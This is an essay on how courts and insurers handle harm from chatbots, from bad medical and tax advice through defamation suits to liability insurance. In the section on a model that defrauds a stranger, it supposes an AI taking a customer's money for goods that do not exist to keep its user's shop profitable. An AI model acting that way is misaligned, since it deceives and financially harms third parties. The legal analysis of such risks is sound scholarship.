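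If a court does find a duty, it must then decide whether the advice was careless. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should ask whether the developer took reasonable care in making and releasing the model. Under that test, the important evidence in Winters's case would be what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o's tendency to reassure people, and what it could have done about it. A court could instead ask whether the chatbot makes more mistakes than a competent doctor, but Ramakrishnan objects that this test will become circular as doctors come to rely on the same models. If nearly all competent doctors use a model that misses 5% of blood clots, they will miss about 5% too, so the model will always look as good as a competent doctor, even if a few cheap changes could have reduced its misses to 1%.

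### The airline that paid for its chatbot's mistake

The best-known decision about a chatbot's costly mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt took the trip and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

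He took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which makes a party liable for a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers understood this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline was responsible for everything on its website, and a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract, but didn't give the tribunal a copy of the relevant terms.

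The deployer, the business that offered the chatbot to customers, paid because it had a commercial relationship with Moffatt and had made the false statement to him. The decision doesn't cover whether the company that built the chatbot could be liable. It isn't binding on other courts, even in Canada, and the sum was tiny. But it fits the usual American approach reasonably well, since negligent misrepresentation is one of the main exceptions to the rule against recovering pure economic loss. Airlines and banks have good reason to check what their chatbots tell customers about refunds and fees. Developers feel that pressure only indirectly, when business customers complain or switch to another developer.

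### Lost money and the terms of service

Suppose a 50-year-old woman takes $100,000 out of a retirement account and asks a chatbot how long she has to move it to a new one without paying tax. In the United States the usual limit is 60 days, but the chatbot's answer is 90. She moves the money after 75 days and owes $32,000 in tax and penalties. If she asked the chatbot on her bank's website, she could make much the same argument as Moffatt, but if she asked ChatGPT, she would have to sue its developer.

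Two old cases explain why courts resist claims like this. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller. The company that had chartered the ship couldn't use it for two weeks and sued the dock for its losses. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the US Supreme Court, rejected the claim because the charterer's rights came from a contract with the ship's owner that the dock knew nothing about.

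*Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) applied similar caution to careless statements. Accountants certified the balance sheet of a company that was insolvent. A lender that was not their client relied on the balance sheet and lost money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, refused to let the lender sue for negligence because he feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class."

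The woman with the retirement account has a stronger case than either plaintiff. She asked the question herself, and the developer's product generated the answer for her alone. Under the modern American rule, a business that carelessly supplies false information can be liable to the limited group of people it means to guide, and she seems to belong to that group. If she passed the answer on to her brother and he missed his deadline too, he would be more like the lender in *Ultramares*.

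OpenAI's terms of service are a bigger problem for her. They warn users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice, which makes it harder to show that she was justified in relying on it. They also limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. She could recover at most $240 of her $32,000 if she paid $20 a month for a subscription, or $100 if she used the free version.

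Such terms are less effective against claims for physical injury. Courts generally don't let the maker of a defective product use a standard contract to escape liability for a consumer's injuries. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a patient gave up the right to sue a hospital for negligence. A court might or might not extend that ruling to a chatbot, but Winters has a much better chance of recovering more than the cap than the woman with the tax bill. A warning to consult a professional could still hurt his case by making his reliance on the chatbot look careless.

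People who use chatbots for legal work have mostly borne the consequences of the chatbots' mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. This seems fair for lawyers, since checking citations is part of their job. It is harsher for a tenant who can't afford a lawyer and asks a chatbot about an eviction notice instead.

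In March 2026 the American insurance company of Nippon Life, a Japanese group, sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled with the insurer, and helped her file many meritless court papers. The insurer wants compensation for the cost of responding. It never used ChatGPT in this dispute and lost only money, so an ordinary negligence claim would face the problem in *Ultramares*. It instead accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, abusing the legal process and practicing law without a license. The first two claims normally require deliberate wrongdoing, which will be difficult to show because OpenAI wasn't aware of the woman's case.

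### A model that defrauds a stranger

Ramakrishnan's "remedial black hole" raises a harder problem, because the model in it cheats a stranger to keep its user's online shop profitable. It might, for example, take $5,000 from a customer for goods that don't exist.

Fraud normally requires someone who knows that a statement is false and intends another person to rely on it. The model may fit that description, but the customer can't sue a model, and neither the owner nor the developer knew about the lie. That leaves negligence, but *Ultramares* blocks the claim if the harm came through a false statement, and *Robins* blocks it if the harm came through some other action, such as redirecting a payment.

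To show how odd this is, Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and repeats plausible remarks about the market, and somebody buys shares because of them and loses money. The trader isn't liable, even if the loss was foreseeable, because he has no special relationship with the buyer. The rule on pure economic loss treats losing a parrot and releasing a model that defrauds people in the same way, though most people would think releasing the model is much worse.

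American courts can usually undo a contract that someone entered because of an important false statement, even if the other party made the statement innocently. The shop owner would then probably have to return the $5,000 to the customer. But this doesn't help the customer if the owner has spent the money and is broke, and it gives the developer no reason to test the next model.

One solution is to make developers liable for their models' wrongs, as employers are for their employees'. Ramakrishnan thinks this would close the gap but miss other companies that might share the blame, such as a testing firm that was hired to look for fraud and did the job badly. He prefers his proposed duty of care, which judges a model's behavior by human standards. He would also let the customer take the case to a jury without further proof of what the developer did carelessly, if the model's behavior closely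 resembled a crime or an intentional tort. This rule would help because an outsider would find it very hard to identify the mistake in a model's training.

Like the false cancer diagnosis, a wrong tax deadline looks like an honest mistake, so Ramakrishnan's duty would not obviously help the woman with the retirement account. But another part of *Ultramares* might help her. Cardozo rejected the lender's negligence claim but let its fraud claim go to trial, reasoning that fraud can include the "pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none." A human adviser who invented a tax rule and cited a nonexistent source could be committing fraud even if the adviser hoped the answer was right. A chatbot that does the same resembles that adviser fairly closely. If courts accepted the comparison, the duty could cover some confident fabrications as well as deliberate schemes, though still not ordinary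 errors in well-supported answers.

### What developers test

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) is a detailed public test of health conversations. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 doctors who had between them practiced in 60 countries wrote criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion adds or subtracts points. For example, a reply might earn 10 points for telling someone to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about chest pain, but lose 8 for suggesting a dangerous drug. A reply that suggests both the ambulance and the drug but doesn't ask about chest pain would get 2 of the 15 available points, or 13%.

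The company also publishes health results for new models. When it released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it reported a 71% reduction in accuracy problems in health answers, according to ArentFox Schiff. More than 260 doctors had contributed by reviewing over 700,000 replies.

Other researchers have found worse results under different conditions. In a Mount Sinai study that ArentFox Schiff describe, ChatGPT Health, a health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. The study collected 960 replies by varying each of 60 clinician-written scenarios in 16 ways. An Oxford study gave more than 1,200 people medical scenarios to work through with a chatbot. Participants chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than people using a search engine. When the chatbots received the full details directly, they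 identified the condition in 94% of cases. Much of the difference arose because people left out symptoms and the chatbots didn't ask about them. A chatbot could therefore do well on a test with complete descriptions and still give poor advice to someone like Winters, who didn't know which symptoms mattered.

OpenAI tests answers about law and money for factual errors. Its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 reports errors on several kinds of question, including financial, tax, legal and regulatory ones. Its announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant reports fewer false statements on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance, but doesn't give separate results for each field. These tests would probably catch an answer that gives a 60-day deadline as 90 days. They are less suited to catching advice that is accurate in general but wrong for the person asking, such as a sound investment tip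 for someone who will need the money next month. OpenAI does not appear to have published a test like *HealthBench* for people seeking help with a tax bill or an eviction.

Other tests of law and finance measure how well models do professional work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compares models with experienced workers on tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and personal financial advisers. Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, include a test of the research that financial analysts do with company filings. These results would help a bank decide whether to buy a model, but they are much less useful for judging what happens when an anxious person with no financial training asks whether to cash in a pension.

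The companies' usage policies distinguish less between medicine and money. Since October 29, 2025, OpenAI has prohibited people from using its services to provide personalized advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is involved. An earlier version also named financial advice. Tech Justice Law presents the October change as a fundamental shift, but OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT's behavior had not changed, and it launched ChatGPT Health less than three months later. Anthropic requires businesses that use its models for consumer advice on health, law or finance to have a qualified professional review the output and to disclose that AI was involved. A developer can easily add another subject to a policy like this, whereas a test like *HealthBench* requires hundreds of experts.

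### Liability, severity or demand?

The difference in testing roughly matches the difference in legal risk. Developers test health advice in the most detail, and wrong health advice can lead to large damages. For legal and financial advice, the most detailed tests serve professional customers, while an ordinary user who loses money has little chance of recovering it.

But severity would predict much the same thing, since a missed blood clot is more likely to kill someone than a missed tax deadline. Customer demand fits at least as well. According to Tech Justice Law, OpenAI has said that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, and the company sells health products. Banks and law firms pay for models that can analyze documents, so developers measure that ability. The timing also counts against lawsuits as a simple explanation, because OpenAI published *HealthBench*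 in May 2025, three months before the Raine family sued and a year before the suit over Sam Nelson.

Consumer legal advice better distinguishes these explanations. A wrong answer about an immigration deadline can lead to deportation, and a wrong answer about a custody hearing can make a parent lose contact with a child. These outcomes are worse than many physical injuries, and many people ask such questions. Severity and consumer demand would both lead us to expect a detailed public test of this advice, but there doesn't seem to be one. The answers are hard to judge because law varies from place to place, but that only partly excuses the gap, since a filing deadline is easier to check than a diagnosis. Liability could also explain it, as could the low profits from customers facing eviction or deportation.

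Publishing health tests also creates legal risk. Nelson's parents argue that ChatGPT's advice to their son "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. A company concerned only with lawsuits might run such tests privately to avoid creating a public standard that plaintiffs could use against it. OpenAI published its standard anyway, which suggests that it also wanted to improve its models, attract customers or both.

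## False statements about named people

Defamation is the tort of harming someone's reputation with a false statement. It doesn't fit the ranking of physical, emotional and economic harm, because a plaintiff can recover for a damaged reputation without any physical injury, and sometimes without proving any loss. If liability makes developers focus on the harms that lead to damages, they should be working hard to stop their chatbots from falsely accusing real people.

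### What a plaintiff has to prove

*Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware trial court decision, lists five elements of defamation. The statement must be defamatory, it must refer to the plaintiff, the defendant must have communicated it to a third party, the third party must understand that it is defamatory, and it must cause an injury. The woman with the false cancer diagnosis has no defamation claim, because the chatbot told only her. If it had told her employer that she was faking an illness, and she had lost her job as a result, she could sue over the lost job and the distress.

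The plaintiff must also prove fault. A private person usually has to show negligence, while a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The US Supreme Court derived that rule from the First Amendment in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964).

Many states presume that the most damaging accusations, such as that someone committed a crime, harmed the plaintiff. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit reporting agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court let the contractor keep a $350,000 award without proof of actual malice, because the report didn't involve a matter of public concern. For statements that do, plaintiffs must prove actual malice to recover presumed damages.

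Tennessee is among the states that don't presume damages, but Adams notes that a plaintiff there can rely on humiliation or emotional distress instead of a financial loss. Distress that would need a special exception in a negligence case is an ordinary item of damages in a defamation case. General liability policies also cover defamation, under the heading "personal and advertising injury".

### Walters v. OpenAI

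Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights commentator, sued OpenAI in Georgia over a statement that one person read. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarized the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the complaint, it replied that it couldn't open links. He kept trying, and it invented a lawsuit that accused Walters of embezzling money from the foundation as its treasurer. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that this was false.

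In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out three grounds:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't read the document, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors.
- **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would make things up, but the court thought this would make the company liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. He was also a public figure, and he couldn't show actual malice.
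- **Damages.** Walters admitted under questioning that the statement had not harmed him, which defeated any presumption that it had. He couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires.

OpenAI had argued that the result would be the same for a newspaper, book or blog, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. That is probably right about damages but doubtful about meaning, because a newspaper that accused a man of embezzlement could hardly escape liability by printing a notice that some of its articles are invented. Tedone (2026) points out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the court's assumption about readers will be harder to sustain as people trust chatbots more.

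The ruling on fault could affect developers more. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to avoid such errors "industry-leading", and Walters didn't offer an expert of his own. Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that a company as dominant as OpenAI in effect sets the standard courts will hold it to. Still, the decision gives developers some legal credit for making their models more accurate in general.

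### Wolf River Electric's lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has much better evidence of harm. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that customers began canceling contracts in late 2024, explaining that they had seen in Google's search results that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. The claim appeared in the AI-written answer at the top of the results. Wolf River tried and failed to correct it with Google's tools, then sued Google in March 2025.

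The California Supreme Court did not let the businesses near the Los Angeles gas leak recover the income they lost when customers stayed away. Wolf River's loss is also financial, but it can sue because its customers left over a false statement about it. If the court hearing its case treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company will probably need to prove only negligence.

Google tried to move the case to federal court. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Judge Jeffrey Bryan held in January 2026 that Google had waited too long, because a letter served with the complaint had already put the plaintiff's 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The case returned to state court, where it appears to still be pending.

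### Robby Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely stated that he took part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The two sides settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

He sued Google in October 2025, asking for $15 million. His complaint lists 22 false statements from August to October 2025, including that he had sexually assaulted a minor and shot a man in the leg. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that Google said his claims mostly concerned errors by its earlier chatbot, Bard, which it had addressed in 2023. That response doesn't fit well with the 2025 dates in the complaint.

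In July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage Starbuck had to show only that he could possibly win, and Google had agreed to assume for the moment that AI output can be defamatory. The main dispute was over actual malice, which has to exist in the mind of someone responsible for the statement. Nobody at Google wrote these statements or read them before they appeared. But Starbuck had sent two letters to Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared, and Adams thought it possible that the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who could have stopped them.

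She also declined to disregard a more unusual allegation, that Google's AI had generated an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against Starbuck and of giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Her decision may be defensible before either side has produced evidence, but the admission deserves no more weight than the "self-report" that ChatGPT wrote for Jacob Irwin, because a model that makes up crimes could have made up the admission too.

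None of these American cases has produced a judgment against a developer. There have also been few of them. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over two years. Although defamation law appears to favor victims, it has so far cost developers little beyond legal fees and any payment Meta made.

### Disclaimers and corrections

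The easiest response to a defamation claim is a warning that the AI makes mistakes. Google relies on one in a suit by James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene was serving a ten-year drug sentence when the FBI offered him early release if he would move to another prison and get a confession from a suspected serial killer. Google's AI Overviews, which summarize search results, allegedly stated that Keene himself was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In a January 2026 brief described in Mealey's' *Google* (2026), the company argued that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not believe an Overview conveyed facts. That argument is awkward for Google because it puts Overviews above everything else on the page. In September, the judge let part of the case continue, finding that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer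 had appeared at all.

A court in Munich rejected a similar argument in June 2026. Google's AI had linked two publishing companies to fraudulent schemes, and Google left the statements up after receiving a formal demand to stop, according to ASIS International (2026). The court treated the AI-written text as Google's own speech and banned Google from repeating the false statements, with fines of up to $285,000 for violations. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that Google plans to appeal.

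A disclaimer may protect the developer, but it doesn't correct the false accusation. A lasting correction helps the victim more. Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac sued Google over an AI Overview that tied him to criminal offenses and allegedly cost him a concert. Search Engine Journal reports that the false summary no longer appears and that Google uses such cases to improve its systems.

In his amended complaint of October 2026, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that he complained three times in 2025 and that Google privately apologized. But he says that in June 2026 an Overview again described him as serving life without parole, this time in Butner, North Carolina, where the man he informed on is a prisoner. In July another allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer". If he is right, the system kept confusing two men who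 appear in the same story, and deleting one false sentence wouldn't stop the model from generating another.

### How a name filter works

Blocking a person's name protects that person more reliably. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. They included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment complaint. OpenAI removed the block on a third name, David Mayer, and said one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

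A filter of this kind runs outside the model and stops any reply that contains a name on a list. It doesn't remove any false association the model has learned, so a user who asks about "the mayor in that bribery case" might still get the same accusation without the name.

The filter also blocks true statements. Hood had helped expose the bribery, but a user who asked about him couldn't learn that. A filter that matches only the letters of a name also can't distinguish between people who share it. A teacher with a student named David Mayer couldn't get help sorting a class list, and a lawyer couldn't get a summary of a contract that a David Mayer had signed.

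Suppose users ask a chatbot about a million different people, and it makes a seriously damaging false statement about 1,000 of them. Ten find out and complain, and the developer filters their names. The chatbot now defames 990 people, so the rate falls from 0.1% to 0.099%. If the developer instead halved the model's errors, it would spare about 500 people. But each of the ten who complained would still have an even chance of being defamed again, even though the developer had been warned about all ten.

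### A repair for one person or a better model

The rules on fault make that choice difficult. Under the negligence standard in *Walters*, a developer benefits from showing that it works hard on accuracy in general. Actual malice depends on what the company knew about a particular statement, and a complaint is the easiest way to prove that it knew. Once someone like Starbuck has written to the legal department, the safest course is to stop the chatbot from ever repeating the accusation about him, which a name filter does quickly. The Munich injunction creates the same incentive because it covers particular statements about two companies.

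Meta first responded to Starbuck with a repair of this kind. He complained that its chatbot had stopped answering written questions about him but still repeated the falsehood aloud. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, publicly apologized and conceded that the fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. In the settlement, Starbuck got a role advising Meta on political bias. His advice could influence the whole model, but it won't necessarily make the model less likely to generate false criminal allegations about private citizens.

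Complaints can still help other people if the developer looks for the cause. Keene's complaint would be useful to an engineer because it points to a general failure, confusing two people who appear in the same sources. Google's statement that it learns from such cases may therefore be true, though it has not shown how much its error rate fell as a result. Developers could also draw the wrong general lesson. *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (Manic, 2026) predicts that liability will make AI search tools cautious, so that they stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify. That would prevent some false accusations but make small honest companies harder to find.

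### Accuracy work for paying customers

Developers had strong reasons to reduce false statements before anyone threatened to sue. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT launched and more than a year before Hood's threat, OpenAI reported that its InstructGPT models made up information about half as often as GPT-3, 21% of the time compared with 41%. The tests used requests from its business customers that called for replies based only on text the customers had supplied. A company that pays for summaries of its documents needs them to be accurate. OpenAI's successful defense in *Walters* therefore rested on a kind of work it was already doing to make its product worth buying.

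OpenAI also tests its models on PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly known facts about people. In April 2025, a month before the *Walters* ruling, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model answered 33% of the questions falsely, about twice the 16% for an earlier model, o1. The new model also gave more correct answers, 59% compared with 47%, because it declined fewer questions. A developer worried mainly about defamation would have trained o3 to decline more. OpenAI released o3 anyway, presumably because it was much better at mathematics and programming, which customers would pay for.

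Most wrong answers on such a test would harm nobody's reputation. An incorrect birthplace and an invented criminal conviction each count as one error, so the score is useful for tracking accuracy but a poor guide to how often a model defames people.

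## Insurance: what counts as bodily injury and as an accident

If a company loses a lawsuit, its insurance may pay the damages. That could weaken a chatbot developer's reason to be careful, unless its insurer charges careless developers more. Insurers sort harms into categories that partly match the ones in tort law. Since January 2026, they have also had standard wording for refusing to cover generative AI at all.

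### How a general liability policy works

Most American businesses buy a general liability policy, and many insurers base theirs on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office. Coverage A applies when the business is liable for property damage or bodily injury, the insurers' term for physical injury. Coverage B applies to "personal and advertising injury", a list of wrongs that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. The standard wording excludes most Coverage B claims against companies whose business is internet search, content or services, so a developer like Google would probably need other insurance for chatbot defamation suits.

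The insurer promises to pay damages and settlements for covered claims, and to hire and pay the defense lawyers. The duty to defend is broader than the duty to pay claims because it applies if any allegation might turn out to be covered, even if the suit is groundless. It usually begins when the lawsuit arrives.

Coverage A applies only if an "occurrence" caused the injury, and the standard policy defines an occurrence as an accident. A developer seeking this coverage therefore has to show that the alleged harm is bodily injury or property damage and that an accident caused it. Financial loss alone does not meet the first requirement. For example, the woman who owed $32,000 because a chatbot got a tax deadline wrong suffered neither bodily injury nor property damage.

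### Is depression a bodily injury?

The standard policy defines bodily injury as "bodily injury, sickness or disease sustained by a person", including any death that results. A heart attack clearly qualifies. Eight months of severe depression might be a "sickness", but courts disagree about whether the sickness has to be bodily.

New York's highest court read "bodily injury" broadly in *Lavanant v. General Accident Insurance* (1992). Tenants had sued their landlords for emotional distress after a ceiling collapsed without physically injuring them. The court reasoned that an ordinary reader could take "sickness" and "disease" to include mental illness, and it interpreted the unclear wording against the insurer that had used it.

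Most states are stricter. California courts have generally held that emotional distress alone isn't bodily injury. In two 1992 cases, New Jersey's highest court based its decision on whether the distress had caused physical symptoms. In *Voorhees v. Preferred Mutual*, the court counted a teacher's distress as bodily injury because it had caused headaches, stomach pains and nausea. In *SL Industries v. American Motorists*, the court ruled that a former employee's distress wasn't bodily injury because it had no physical symptoms.

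Under the New Jersey rule, small physical symptoms can determine whether a claim is covered, much as they could determine whether a distress claim succeeded under the old tort rules. Jacob Irwin, who says he went days without sleep and reacted badly to medication, would have a fair chance of bringing his claim within OpenAI's policy there. Hannah Madden's lawyers describe no physical symptoms in their summary of her case, so her claim would probably fall outside it. Insurers can also change the definition of bodily injury, and lawyers interviewed in *Meta Coverage Ruling Hinged On Intentional Conduct Claims* (Flesch, 2026) note that coverage for mental harm varies by policy.

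### Hartford v. Instagram

The most important recent ruling on insurance for psychological harm from software concerns social media. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faces about 3,400 complaints on behalf of children who used its platforms, about 1,700 from school districts and local governments, and suits by 43 states. The children's complaints allege addiction, depression and self-harm. The school districts and states want to recover what they spent on a youth mental health crisis they blame on the platforms.

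Meta asked its insurers to pay for its defense. They refused most of the claims but agreed to defend some of the children's suits while reserving the right to dispute coverage later. Hartford then sued in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, and companies in the Chubb group joined in asking the court to declare that the insurers owed no defense.

In *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026), Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court agreed with the insurers on February 27, 2026. The decision applies California law, under which a deliberate act is not an accident unless something "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen" happens and produces the damage. Rennie therefore asked whether the complaints alleged anything other than deliberate conduct and, if not, whether they described such an event.

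Meta pointed out that many of the plaintiffs were suing for negligence. Rennie considered the facts alleged rather than the label. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta had chosen its features to keep users engaged, and it did not matter whether Meta meant to hurt anyone. He relied partly on cases about landowners who hired contractors to cut trees on land they wrongly believed was theirs. The cutting was deliberate despite the mistake, whereas dropping a chainsaw would have been an accident. In another case, an insurer did not have to defend a maker of gun accessories against suits over a mass shooting because the plaintiffs objected to advertising the company had chosen, not to a misprint in it.

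Some plaintiffs also alleged that Meta had carelessly failed to warn users. Rennie treated these allegations as claims about misleading statements, which California courts don't count as accidents. He also treated them as inseparable from the deliberate design. But he said in a footnote that a failure to warn might be a separate basis for negligence, and that Meta had not argued the point separately.

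On whether the harm was an accident, Meta argued that it had not foreseen the injuries and that other people had posted the harmful content. California's supreme court had once treated a man's sexual assault of a child as an accident from the standpoint of the construction company that hired him, because the company had not foreseen it. Rennie thought Meta's position was closer to that of an opioid distributor whose insurers did not have to defend it. Addiction was a foreseeable result of flooding the market with opioids, even though doctors and pharmacists stood between the distributor and the users. Harm to children was likewise not a "mere fortuity" if Meta had designed its platforms to hold their attention and show them other people's posts.

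### Was the ruling right?

Policyholders' lawyers dislike the decision. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, most courts treat the result of a deliberate act as an occurrence if the policyholder neither expected nor intended that result. The firm also sees no clear reason to treat deliberately designed software differently from anything else designed deliberately. William Um, a lawyer whom Flesch quotes, thinks the ruling would undo many earlier decisions in favor of coverage.

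Their objection has some force. A ladder company chooses the width of its rungs on purpose, but if someone falls because the rungs are too narrow, most people would call the fall an accident. Businesses buy insurance largely for injuries of this kind. Rennie could reply that ladders aren't designed to make people fall, whereas Meta allegedly designed its features to prolong use. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on treating heavy use and the resulting depression as nearly the same event, and plenty of teenagers use Instagram heavily without becoming depressed.

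A month after the ruling, a Los Angeles jury found Meta negligent in the first of the California state trials, in a case brought by a plaintiff known as KGM. Meta asked Rennie to reconsider, arguing that the verdict proved a jury could regard its conduct as accidental. He refused on May 13, 2026. The Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026) explains that a company can be negligent without there being an "accident" in the insurance sense, and that the duty to defend depends on the allegations and on what insurers knew when Meta asked for help, not on later evidence.

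Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on June 11, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026). News reports up to early December mention no decision. Google has a similar dispute with its insurers. Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight* reports that a California court will hear it instead of Rennie. California judges may read their state's law differently than Rennie did.

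Rennie did not decide whether the children had suffered bodily injury or whether the insurers must pay any damages Meta ends up owing. The duty to pay damages is generally narrower than the duty to defend, so Meta's prospects look poor.

### Applying the accident rule to chatbots

Suits over attachment to a chatbot closely resemble the suits against Meta. Megan Garcia alleged that Character Technologies deliberately made its characters seem human, and that this kept her son talking to them. Her focus on design helped her product liability claims survive, but under Rennie's reasoning it would make the company less likely to get insurance coverage. Recamara (2026), in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, makes the same point about social media, where plaintiffs attack the design partly because a federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post.

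If an insurer doesn't have to pay, a family that wins a judgment against a company like Character Technologies, which went bankrupt, may collect very little. This would matter little in a suit against Google, which can pay a large judgment itself.

Wrong answers fit the idea of an accident better. Nobody at OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should tell Bowen Wan to hide her medication change from her doctor, as her parents allege it did. An insurer could respond that OpenAI deliberately released a model it knew would sometimes give bad medical advice. In one case Rennie cites, a builder installed carpet tiles knowing that moisture might damage the floor, though it underestimated the risk. The court held that the damage was not an accident.

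If courts applied that case strictly to chatbots, a developer could lose its coverage by testing its model. A company that measures and publishes how often its model gives dangerous advice has plainly foreseen that some users will get it. Plaintiffs already cite such tests, as Sam Nelson's parents did in their suit over his overdose. But in a case about asbestos, California courts also distinguished general knowledge that a product might hurt someone from awareness that harm is practically certain. A published error rate usually shows only general knowledge, so a developer should have a decent argument for keeping its coverage. It would still be safer for policies to state that testing a model doesn't make the harm from its later mistakes expected.

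### Rite Aid and the kind of loss

An earlier Delaware case, *ACE American Insurance v. Rite Aid* (2022), concerned what the plaintiffs had lost rather than whether the defendant's conduct was accidental. Two Ohio counties sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its opioid sales, seeking the cost of responding to the opioid epidemic. Rite Aid's insurer, part of the Chubb group, refused to defend the chain in the suit.

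The policy covered damages "because of personal injury", including damages that any person or organization claimed for care resulting from an injury. The trial court thought the counties' claims met this wording, since the counties had spent money on medical care for injured residents. The state supreme court reversed that decision by four votes to one, as Insurance Journal's *Insurer Need Not Defend Drug Chain in Opioid Suits* (2022) reports, because the counties were suing for their own economic losses, not for any particular resident's injury.

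In August 2025, the court applied the same rule to suits against the pharmacy chain CVS by hospitals and health insurers as well as governments. Bloomberg Law's *AIG, Chubb Beat CVS in Delaware on Opioid Litigation Claims* (2025) quotes the court's requirement that the damages be because of "any specific person's bodily injury" or damage to specific property.

Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm among students, and their school district sues the developer for the $500,000 it spent on extra counselors. Under *Rite Aid*, the developer's insurer would not have to defend the suit. If one student's parents sued over $500,000 in hospital bills after a suicide attempt, their claim would satisfy *Rite Aid* but might still fail the accident test in *Hartford*.

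Meta's insurers also made the *Rite Aid* argument about the school districts' and states' claims, but Rennie didn't need to consider it. They might have lost on it outside Delaware. Barnes & Thornburg report that most courts read "because of" to include costs resulting from an injury, such as paying to treat it.

### Verisk's exclusions for generative AI

Insurers who want to avoid these disputes can exclude AI altogether. In January 2026, Verisk introduced three standard endorsements for this purpose, each a page that changes the terms of the main policy. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes the coverage they remove.

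| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes when generative AI is the source |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate policy for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

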